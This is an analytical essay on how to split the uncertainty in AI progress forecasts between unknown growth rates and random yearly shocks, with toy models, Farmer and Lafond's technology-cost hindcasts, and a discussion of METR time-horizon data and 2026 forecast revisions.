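If the forecaster estimates the growth rate from the history of the same process, past shocks determine how wrong her estimate is likely to be. Say she averages the gains over *m* years. Each gain is the true rate plus a shock with variance *σ*², so the average has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Four years of data with shocks of one doubling give a standard deviation of 0.5, which is the value in the table. Putting *σ*²/*m* in place of *s*² gives

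variance after *T* years = *σ*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

parameter share = *T*/(*T* + *m*)

The parameters' share of the variance doesn't depend on the size of the shocks. With *m* years of history, parameters and noise contribute equally to the variance of a forecast *m* years ahead. METR's time-horizon record goes back to 2019, so by this formula parameters account for a little under half the variance of a six-year forecast. If the forecaster uses only the steeper trend since 2024, parameters account for nearly 70%.

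Measuring progress more often over the same period doesn't improve the estimate of the growth rate. The average yearly gain is the last level minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the readings in between cancel out. Monthly readings would improve the estimate of the size of the shocks, but estimating the growth rate more precisely would require a longer record or another kind of evidence.

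### From levels to dates

A forecaster who cares about dates can convert both parts. Let *D* be the distance to the milestone in doublings and *μ* the central growth rate. The milestone is due after *D*/*μ* years, by which time the shocks have a variance of *σ*²*D*/*μ*. Making up a shortfall of one doubling takes 1/*μ* years, so dividing that variance by *μ*² turns it into a variance in years:

variance of the date from shocks = *Dσ*²/*μ*³

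This is also the exact variance of the first crossing time when shocks arrive continuously. For a milestone 12 doublings away at 3 doublings a year, the variance is 12/27, so the standard deviation is about 0.67 years. Checking the level only at year-ends makes the recorded dates somewhat later and more spread out.

If only the growth rate is uncertain, the date is *D* divided by the rate, and a small error of *s* in the rate moves the date by about *Ds*/*μ*². Here that is 12 × 0.5/9, or 0.67 years, the same as the contribution from shocks. The two match because the expected wait is four years, which is when shocks and the growth rate contribute equally to the spread in the level. For a milestone 30 doublings away, shocks contribute a standard deviation of 1.1 years and the growth rate contributes 1.7 years. For a milestone 3 doublings away, shocks contribute 0.33 years and the growth rate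 contributes 0.17 years.

Adding the variances from the parameters and the noise gives a combined standard deviation of 0.94 years for the date of the 12-doubling milestone. The true figure is about 1.06 years, partly because the shocks have a larger effect when growth is slower. They spread the date by 1.2 years in a run that grows at 2 doublings a year, but by only 0.4 years at 4 doublings a year. In the slower run, the shocks have longer to build up and each lost doubling takes longer to recover.

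### A test on 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived the same *T* + *T*²/*m* formula for forecasts of technology costs and tested it on historical data. They gathered cost or price histories for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. The technologies range from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer, and many of the histories cover only 15 or 20 years. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity.

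They tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a point in the past and comparing the forecast with what happened next:

1. Choose a technology and a past year, and ignore all later data.
2. Average the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost, and calculate their standard deviation.
3. Extend the average change up to 20 years ahead.
4. Subtract the forecast from the recorded cost in each later year, and divide the error by the standard deviation from step 2. This puts steady and volatile technologies on one scale.
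5. Repeat for every possible starting year and every technology.

The procedure produced 6,391 forecasts. A window of five changes is very short, but Farmer and Lafond chose it to get as many forecasts as they could.

Estimating the size of the shocks from so few changes adds further error. It multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated standard deviation, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for a five-year window. It also replaces the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails. If the toy forecaster with four years of data knows that *σ* is 1, her 95% interval for the level four years ahead is 12 doublings plus or minus 5.5. If she has estimated *σ* as 1 from those four years, the interval is 12 plus or minus 9.

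The real errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the predicted rate, but with independent shocks the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change in cost include a fraction *θ* of the previous year's shock. With *θ* at 0.63, predicted and actual errors agreed well for forecasts 3 to 20 years ahead. At one and two years, the real errors were somewhat larger than predicted, but sampling error could explain the difference.

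This carry-over multiplies the noise part and the parameter part by almost the same factor, about 1.7 for a five-year window and up to 1.9 for a long one. It affects the parameter part because past surprises that carry over also make the estimated growth rate less reliable. Forecasts become wider, but the parameter share stays close to *T*/(*T* + *m*).

They also compared the whole distribution of errors with the predicted one. Because the forecasts overlap heavily, they simulated thousands of datasets from the model and measured how far each differed from the prediction. With *θ* at 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets differed at least as much as the real one, depending on the measure, so the model passed the test. With *θ* at 0.25, only 0.1% to 1.1% did, so the model failed, and a model with independent shocks did even worse.

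The match in the size of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond picked 0.63 to produce it. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gives only about 0.25. The match in how the errors grow over 20 years is more convincing, since adjusting one number can't do much to create it. The choice of technologies is a bigger limitation for anyone worried about a slowdown. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies based on improvement over their full records, which a forecaster in the past could not have seen, so the test provides little evidence about technologies that looked promising and then stalled. Even among the technologies they kept, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

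They applied the formula to solar panel prices. Using 33 years of price changes, with an average decline of about 10% a year and shocks of about 15%, they estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the carry-over, the chance is about 1%. Because the forecast looks 17 years ahead from a 33-year record, parameter uncertainty accounts for only about a third of its variance. It would account for most of the variance in a 17-year forecast of AI progress based on a record a quarter as long.

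The method also depends on treating shocks as permanent. People who fit a straight line to logarithms usually treat deviations from the line as temporary, like measurement noise. Suppose a forecaster has nine yearly readings with deviations of about one doubling. If the deviations are temporary, the slope of her line has a standard error of 0.13 doublings a year. If they are shocks that accumulate, the average yearly gain has a standard error of 0.35. Farmer and Lafond found that treating shocks as permanent gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range. A confidence interval from a fitted trend line may therefore considerably understate parameter uncertainty, as well as leave out future shocks.

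Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. The standard deviation of the yearly shocks was roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, plus a small constant. If AI capability followed the same relationship, growth of 3 doublings a year would come with shocks of about 2.3 doublings, more than twice the one doubling assumed in the toy model. This extrapolates a relationship found in cost data well beyond the fastest-improving technology, so it is at best weak evidence that one doubling is too small. Larger shocks would matter most to a forecaster whose growth rate comes from outside the series. If she kept *s* at 0.5 and raised *σ* to 2.3, shocks would account for most of the spread for the first 21 years instead of the first four.

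Some of this noise might have causes that a forecaster could measure. One candidate is production, since Wright's law holds that costs fall as producers gain experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts that extend the trend in time. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction. Accounting for production therefore explained little of the apparent noise.

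### Splitting the variance of any model

Most AI forecasting models are too complicated for a formula like *σ*²*T* + *s*²*T*², but a more general rule applies to any model whose output has a finite variance. It is the law of total variance:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | parameters]) + E[Var(*Y* | parameters)]

*Y* is any output, such as the level of capability in 2030. The parameter part, Var(E[*Y* | parameters]), measures how much the average outcome varies when the parameters change. The noise part, E[Var(*Y* | parameters)], is the spread that remains when the parameters are fixed, averaged over their possible values.

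For example, suppose the growth rate is either 2.5 or 3.5 doublings a year, with equal probability, and the yearly shocks are still one doubling. After four years the average level is 10 doublings at the slow rate and 14 at the fast one. Each is 2 away from the overall average of 12, so the parameter part of the variance is 2² = 4. The four shocks have a variance of 4 at either rate, so the noise part is also 4 and the total is 8. The parameter part is 50% of the total, and this share is the Sobol index of all the parameters taken as one group.

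In a simulation, the modeller can estimate both parts with the two-layer design that engineers use for wind on buildings, also called nested simulation:

1. In an outer loop, draw *K* sets of parameters.
2. In an inner loop, make *N* runs with each set, using fresh shocks every time. Record the average and the variance of the *N* outcomes.
3. Average the *K* variances to estimate the noise part.
4. Take the variance of the *K* averages, and subtract the noise part divided by *N*, to estimate the parameter part.

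The subtraction in step 4 is necessary because an average of a few runs still contains some noise. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, prove that without it the method overstates the parameter part by exactly the noise part divided by *N*. In the four-year example, two inner runs per draw without the subtraction would give a parameter part of 6 instead of 4, and a share of 75% instead of 50%. With a single inner run, all of the variance would seem to come from parameters. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (2022) shows that this kind of bias depends only on the number of inner runs, so more outer draws would not reduce it. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) makes the subtraction before calculating its Sobol indices.

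Zhang and Chen work out how to divide a fixed number of runs between the loops when the modeller skips the subtraction. The number of outer draws should grow with the total number of runs to the power 2/3, and the number of inner runs for each draw with the total to the power 1/3. In the toy example at four years, a million runs should be divided into 10,000 growth rates with 100 histories each.

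Another method, which takes less computation, is to run each parameter draw just twice, with different shocks. The two outcomes share only their parameters, so their covariance (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) equals the part of the variance that comes from the parameters. Tadepalli used the same kind of paired runs to rank his inputs. The method's error shrinks faster as the number of runs grows than that of the uncorrected nested method, although it is unreliable when the parameter part is very small. If a model runs in seconds, its developers can easily double the number of runs to learn whether most of the spread comes from uncertain parameters or from noise.

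### What remains after averaging out the noise

Some forecasts calculate the average outcome for each set of parameters and report only how those averages vary. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of critical infrastructure. For each kind they multiply four quantities:

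expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these quantities for one kind of attack, and simulated experts run on a language model did so for all nine kinds. Each estimate has a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a stated confidence that the true value lies between those two. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Each draw therefore yields an expected harm, not the harm in a particular year. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), states that the experts' intervals describe their own uncertainty rather than chance variation in the quantity.

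The resulting charts show uncertainty about mean annual risk. In terms of the law of total variance, they include the variance from uncertain parameters but leave out the variance from random noise. How much this matters depends on how common the attacks are. With 10,000 similar, independent successful attacks a year, noise would typically change the annual total by only about 1%, so the actual total would be close to the mean.

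For rare attacks, by contrast, noise can account for nearly all of the spread. In an invented example, each successful attack does $1 billion of damage, and experts are split evenly between expecting one every 20 years and three every 20 years. A chart of mean risk would show only two values for expected annual harm, $50 million and $150 million. The harm would actually be zero in most years and $1 billion or more in about one year in ten. Uncertainty about the rate accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a year's harm. Someone who mistook the chart for a forecast of next year's losses would conclude that a billion-dollar loss was impossible.

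Murray and colleagues mainly want to compare risk with and without AI assistance, and reporting the mean is reasonable for that. They acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount. They also expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning rare, enormous losses contribute much of the average. The inner loop would have to draw those losses one by one to show how bad a single year could be.

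Draw-once forecasts of AI progress have the same gap. Averaging the level in the combined toy model over many histories for each growth rate would give the straight lines of the draw-once ensemble.

### A growth rate that wanders

The split between parameters and noise is clear only if the growth rate is really fixed. Suppose instead that the rate itself takes a random step at the start of each year, with a standard deviation of *q*, and that nothing pulls it back. A step in year one affects every later year, a step in year two affects all but one, and so on. A step that affects *k* years changes the final level by *k* times its size, so the steps add

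*q*²(1² + 2² + … + *T*²) = *q*²*T*(*T* + 1)(2*T* + 1)/6

to the variance. For large *T* this is close to *q*²*T*³/3, so it eventually overtakes both of the other parts. With *q* at a quarter of a doubling a year, the contributions to the variance are as follows.

| Years ahead | Shocks | Unknown starting rate | Wandering rate | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
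| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 24 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 179 | 17.3 |

A modeller who draws these steps inside each run would count them as process noise, while one who assumes a fixed rate and widens its distribution to be safe would count much the same uncertainty as parameter uncertainty. Their forecasts for the next few years could be almost identical.

A short record can't settle whether the growth rate is fixed or wanders. Suppose a forecaster with eight years of data compares average growth in the first four years with that in the last four. If the rate is fixed, shocks alone typically make the two averages differ by 0.71 doublings a year. If the rate wanders as in the table, the typical difference is 0.82. She has only one difference to look at, and almost any plausible value would be consistent with either assumption. Yet by year 20 the wandering rate raises the standard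 deviation of her forecast from 11 doublings to 17.

Wandering also limits how much a longer history helps in estimating the current rate. Older data help average out the shocks, but they reflect a rate that has since changed. With the values in the table, a simple average of past gains is most accurate when it covers about seven years, and even then it typically misses the current rate by half a doubling a year.

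Farmer and Lafond's results give some evidence that growth rates wander less in practice than in the table. Their forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the window from four years to 16, which would not happen if rates wandered that much. They also note that a varying rate can easily make squared errors grow faster than the square of the forecast length, but over 20 years they found no strong support for errors growing faster than their formula predicts. However, only a minority of the technologies have records long enough for the 16-year test, and Farmer and Lafond say that most series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. Their evidence makes a fixed rate a reasonable default for an ordinary technology, but less so for AI, where the trend has already steepened once in a record of under eight years.

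### Feedback and infinite values

Feedback also changes the split. If each doubling already gained adds a quarter of a doubling to yearly growth in the toy model, every disturbance grows by 25% a year. A shock in year one is 2.4 times as large by the end of year five, so early shocks no longer fade in importance. The table compares the parameter share of the variance with and without feedback when the forecaster is unsure of the starting growth rate by half a doubling.

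| Years ahead | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 71% | 64% |
| 20 | 83% | 69% |

Without feedback, the share of the spread that comes from parameters climbs towards 100% as the forecast extends further ahead. With feedback, the share levels off at about 69%, because the same compounding enlarges both the early shocks and the error in the starting rate. Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback would raise the parameter share again, because an error in the compounding rate grows even faster. Whether parameters dominate distant forecasts therefore depends on which parameters are uncertain and where they enter the equations.

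The calculation fails if capability can become infinite at a finite date. If an ensemble contains superexponential curves like those in the AI 2027 model, some runs may have no finite level after three years. Even one such run in a thousand makes the average level infinite and the variance undefined.

Using dates instead of levels avoids the problem of infinite variance if every run reaches the milestone. In Roodman's model of economic history, where practically all runs explode, parameters account for about two thirds of the variance in explosion dates and shocks for one third, according to a rough calculation from his published ranges. In models where progress can stall, some runs never reach the milestone, so the dates have no finite variance either.

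A yes-or-no question avoids both difficulties. If *Y* is 1 when a run has reached the milestone by a given date and 0 when it hasn't, its variance is at most 0.25, and the law of total variance still applies. But the share that comes from parameters may differ from the share for levels. In the combined toy model, the level has a 50% chance of being 12 or more after four years, so the variance of *Y* for that milestone is 0.25. If the growth rate were known, the probability could be anything from near 0 to near 1, and with these numbers every value in between is equally likely. The variance of that probability is 1/12, so parameters account for a third of the variance for the milestone, compared with half for the level at the same date.

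## How new data should change the forecast

New data can narrow a forecaster's uncertainty about the growth rate, but not about future shocks. In the combined toy model, with standard deviations of 0.5 for the growth rate and 1 for each yearly shock, next year's gain has a standard deviation of 1.12 doublings. Twelve years of data would halve her uncertainty about the rate, to 0.25, but the gain in the thirteenth year would still have a standard deviation of 1.03.

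### A year with 5 doublings

Suppose a forecaster expects 3 doublings a year and the first year brings 5. The trend may be faster than she thought, the year may have been lucky, or the capability measurements may be wrong. She can use Bayes' theorem to estimate how much each explanation contributed to the 2 extra doublings. She weights each possible growth rate the way Bayesian model averaging weights whole models, so a rate gains more weight the more likely it made a year of 5 doublings.

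With bell curves, this comes down to a weighted average in which each piece of evidence has a weight of 1 divided by its variance. Her prior estimate has a weight of 1/0.5² = 4. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the new year has a weight of 1, and the new estimate is

(4 × 3 + 1 × 5) / 5 = 3.4 doublings a year

with a standard deviation of 0.45. She puts most of the surprise down to luck. If she assumes that shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the year has a weight of 25 and her estimate jumps to (4 × 3 + 25 × 5)/29, or about 4.7.

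The size of the surprise is also evidence about the noise. If shocks were as small as 0.2, a year with 5 or more doublings would have a chance of about 1 in 10,000. With shocks of 1, the chance would be about 4%. A forecaster who initially thought the two noise levels equally likely would end up about 99% sure of the larger one, and her estimate of the growth rate would stay close to 3.4.

Measurement error needs different treatment, as the table shows for the milestone 12 doublings from the start.

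| Assumption | Growth rate | Level after year one | Milestone due after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be 3, the rest is luck | 3 | 5 | 3.3 years |
| Uncertain rate, shocks of 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 3.1 years |
| Uncertain rate, shocks of 0.2 | 4.7 | 5 | 2.5 years |
| Uncertain rate, no shocks, measurement error of 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 years |

Two of the rows have the same growth rate, but their forecasts differ by nearly half a year because a lucky year, unlike a misreading, leaves AI more capable.

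More data can make a forecast date less certain. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of data should narrow its forecast for the Automated Coder, it replied that it should on average, but that a forecast that moves later might also become less certain. The toy model behaves this way. By the approximate formulas for dates, the standard deviation of the milestone's date starts at 0.94 years. After a year with 5 doublings, it falls to 0.50, because the milestone is closer and growth is faster. After a year with only 1 doubling, it rises to 1.07, even though the forecaster knows the growth rate better than before.

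### Reweighting the runs

Few forecasting models are simple enough for a formula like this, but a modeller can make the same update with runs she already has:

1. For each run, look up the value it gives for the quantity that someone has now measured.
2. Give the run a weight of exp(−(measured − simulated)²/(2*σ*²)), where *σ* is the typical size of any noise that the run itself leaves out.
3. If there are several independent measurements, multiply their weights.
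4. Divide every weight by the total, and read the percentiles off the weighted runs.

In the draw-once ensemble, with *σ* at 1 and a measured gain of 5, a run with a growth rate of 4 gets a weight of 0.61 and a run with a rate of 3 gets 0.14, so the faster run counts about 4.5 times as much. Across the ensemble, the weighted average rate is 3.4, as before.

Reweighting works badly when the measurement is far from most of the ensemble's predictions. With *σ* at 1, 10,000 weighted runs are about as informative as 5,700 ordinary ones. With *σ* at 0.2, they are only about as informative as nine, because a handful of extreme runs carry nearly all the weight. The modeller then has to draw many more runs from that extreme part of the ensemble, and should probably ask whether the model is valid there.

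A cruder method is to discard every run that doesn't match the measurement. If the runs contain both uncertain rates and yearly shocks, this gives the right answer without any weights. Among runs near 5 doublings after one year, some have high growth rates and others had favourable shocks, and their average rate is 3.4. The same filter gives the wrong answer in a draw-once ensemble, which has no yearly shocks. Only about 3 runs in 100,000 reach 5 doublings, and all of them have a growth rate of at least 5, so filtering turns the whole surprise into a permanent trend. A modeller who leaves yearly shocks out of the runs therefore has to allow for them when comparing the runs with data.

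Step 3 requires independent measurements, but related benchmarks often aren't independent. For example, METR notes that its time horizons at 20% and 80% success rates aren't fully independent of its 50% horizon, because all three come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. A forecaster who updated on each in turn would count much of the same evidence more than once.

### Four readings of METR's trend

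METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the 50% time horizon: 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. All three calculations include the newest models, so the estimates share data. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR already suspected in the original paper that the trend had sped up in 2024.

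The recent pace could reflect a lasting change in the growth rate, or the start of superexponential growth, in which case the pace will keep increasing. It could also be a temporary boost from companies scaling up reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo thinks this is likely, and *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, takes the same view and expects the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Or the underlying rate may not have changed, and progress over the last two years was faster by chance. The table shows how many doublings each explanation implies over the following two years. The superexponential row assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the temporary boost row assumes that the boost lasts another six months.

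| Reading | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change to 89 days | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Superexponential from 89 days | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Temporary boost, then 196 days | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Luck around a steady 196 days | 1.9 | 1.9 |

One more year of data would not clearly distinguish these interpretations. A lasting change and superexponential growth differ by less than one doubling in the first year, about the size of a typical shock in the toy model. By the end of the second year, they are about eight doublings apart. A slow year would be evidence against both, but it could mean that either a boost or a lucky streak had ended. Data on how companies divide their training compute would help more to tell those two causes apart than another data point would.

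Luck is a more plausible explanation for the faster growth if yearly shocks are large. Growing at 4.1 doublings a year instead of 1.9 for two years adds about 4.5 doublings. With independent yearly shocks of 1 doubling, the chance of a surplus that large is less than 1 in 1,000. With shocks of 2.3 doublings, the size suggested by Farmer and Lafond's cost data, it is about 1 in 12. These figures somewhat understate the chance of finding a lucky streak, because forecasters picked out 2024 as a turning point after seeing the data.

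### How well METR can measure a time horizon

Some of the apparent change comes from the measurements. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and each AI typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, *h* is about 12 hours. The curve is so shallow that the 80% horizon is just over an hour.

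METR's March 2026 analysis tested how much such results depend on its choices. In one test, the analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though it now had more successes. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls below 50% at a longer task length, where data are scarce.

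The choice of tasks matters more. About 15% of the suite is public, and without the public tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Strong results on a few public research-engineering tasks account for nearly all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. At 89 days per doubling, the gap equals about two months of progress. *How to game the METR plot* raises a similar concern about another part of the suite, where only 14 tasks covered the lengths that mattered most and one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly.

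Human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of attempts by human testers fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, usually to within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than estimated, because a task is more likely to top the list if its estimate is too high. Correcting for this might lower the newest models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. Its published confidence intervals, which reflect the choice of tasks but not this error, often extend a factor of two in both directions.

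These problems affect the level of the horizon more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every AI's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The check could not cover the possibility that METR used stronger people for harder tasks, which could make the trend itself wrong.

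An error that affects only the newest models changes the trend modestly. One of METR's corrections cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, or about 0.64 doublings. Spread over two years, that lowers growth by about 0.3 doublings a year, or 8% of the recent rate.

Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. When METR introduced its current suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated growth rate rose by about 0.75 doublings a year, more than the standard deviation in the toy forecaster's prior, although the AI systems hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

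Equal steps on the chart may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the doublings since 2023 may have been easier for this reason. This can't explain the most recent ones, because the leading measured horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to 12 hours a year later, well beyond the two-to-30-minute range.

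### Measurements since October 2026

The most influential new evidence concerns one company, Anthropic. METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. They used an index that Anthropic builds from many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

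The interval does not include all the uncertainty. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), puts the growth at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since, and adds that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give a speedup factor from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 18 points a year, for instance, 29 would be a speedup factor of only 1.6. The index also covers tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI performance may improve faster than on other work.

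The points also fit a mixture of chance and trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart as a single jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. In the toy model, the jump is a shock that raises the level once, so only the change in slope should affect the forecast growth rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump alone could explain the public models but argues that it can't explain the unreleased ones. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report was "missing too much".

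On 20 November, METR updated its time horizon chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but AI remains weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A forecaster should therefore be more cautious about extending the coding trend to setting research direction than to further coding tasks.

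Data from real work point to slower growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's curve to these four figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is much slower than doubling every 89 days but still faster than every 196. The October horizon is also far below METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly misleading, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening at an 80% success rate. His evidence bears directly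 on useful work, but it covers only a few months and mostly comes from one company's own estimates.

### How forecasters revised in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times during the year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032, slightly before the date he had given in December, to mid-2030. The first reason listed is the switch to METR's new task suite. The switch counts as new data about AI because the new tasks gave better measurements of existing models, but it doesn't show that progress sped up. A forecaster who had used the new suite from the start would have revised less.

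Forecasters sometimes revise a forecast without new data. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster first said their medians were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. They then corrected this, mostly because they had thought harder about the question, and added that their views weren't very stable.

The August revision mainly changed the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate how far away an Automated Coder is. One uses company revenue, and the other, their favourite, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles, then extend the trend. To take invented figures, if uplift were 1.5 and an Automated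 Coder required 5, uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings. Their dates became only slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, the METR assessment contradicted the August forecasts. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's August ensemble, their most aggressive. They kept the model and its parameter distributions and selected the runs that matched the new estimate.

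They also switched to a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AIs. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder in their model, so comparing April's mid-2028 with November's dates understates how far their forecast moved. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Its median date in the filtered runs is February 2027.

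Predictions became later when the group added a second measurement, requiring runs to also show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. Most runs that reach 1.7 by November have been accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months implies, so the extra condition removes the steepest ones. A single reading isn't enough to distinguish a fast-rising path from one that has been high for some time.

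The group's simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. New data drove this revision more than the one in August, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the group's runs are deterministic, so the filter attributes the whole speedup to parameters and none of it to random noise. Second, the size of the speedup is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and at 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would account for a factor of only 1.24. Third, the model may be wrong, since its ensemble gave the outcome less than a 4% chance. If a forecaster starts out 90% confident in such a model and thinks the alternatives would have given the outcome a 40% chance, her confidence in the model should fall to 47% after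 she sees the outcome. The group looked for errors in its equations and parameters but reached no firm conclusion.

Some observers thought the revision was too large or overdue. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He asks why anyone should be so sensitive to particular points on Anthropic's chart when the AI companies had been reporting faster progress for months. It is fair to call the revision overdue if the forecaster had no reason to distrust those reports. If she thought them exaggerated, a partly independent check should change her forecast more than another company statement would.

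### Scoring forecasts against one history

Forecasters can learn from how earlier predictions turned out. *Think Fast* predicted how long a task AI could do without writing out its reasoning. Its median forecast was that this time horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's September 2026 model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so AI passed seven minutes more than a year early.

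We can't judge much from a miss like this without the rest of the distribution, since half of all outcomes should fall on the early side of a good median. The better measure is how much probability a forecast gave to what happened. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of that probability. By this standard, Kokotajlo's August ensemble did badly on the November speedup, if METR's estimate is right. But even if a forecaster's probabilities are perfectly accurate, events given a 4% chance will happen about once in every 25 independent questions.

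One outcome also can't show whether a forecast has the right spread. Suppose one toy forecast includes only yearly shocks and gives the level after four years a standard deviation of 2 doublings, while another also includes uncertain parameters and gives 2.8. If the level ends up 3 doublings above the central estimate they share, the evidence favours the wider forecast by only about 1.2 to 1.

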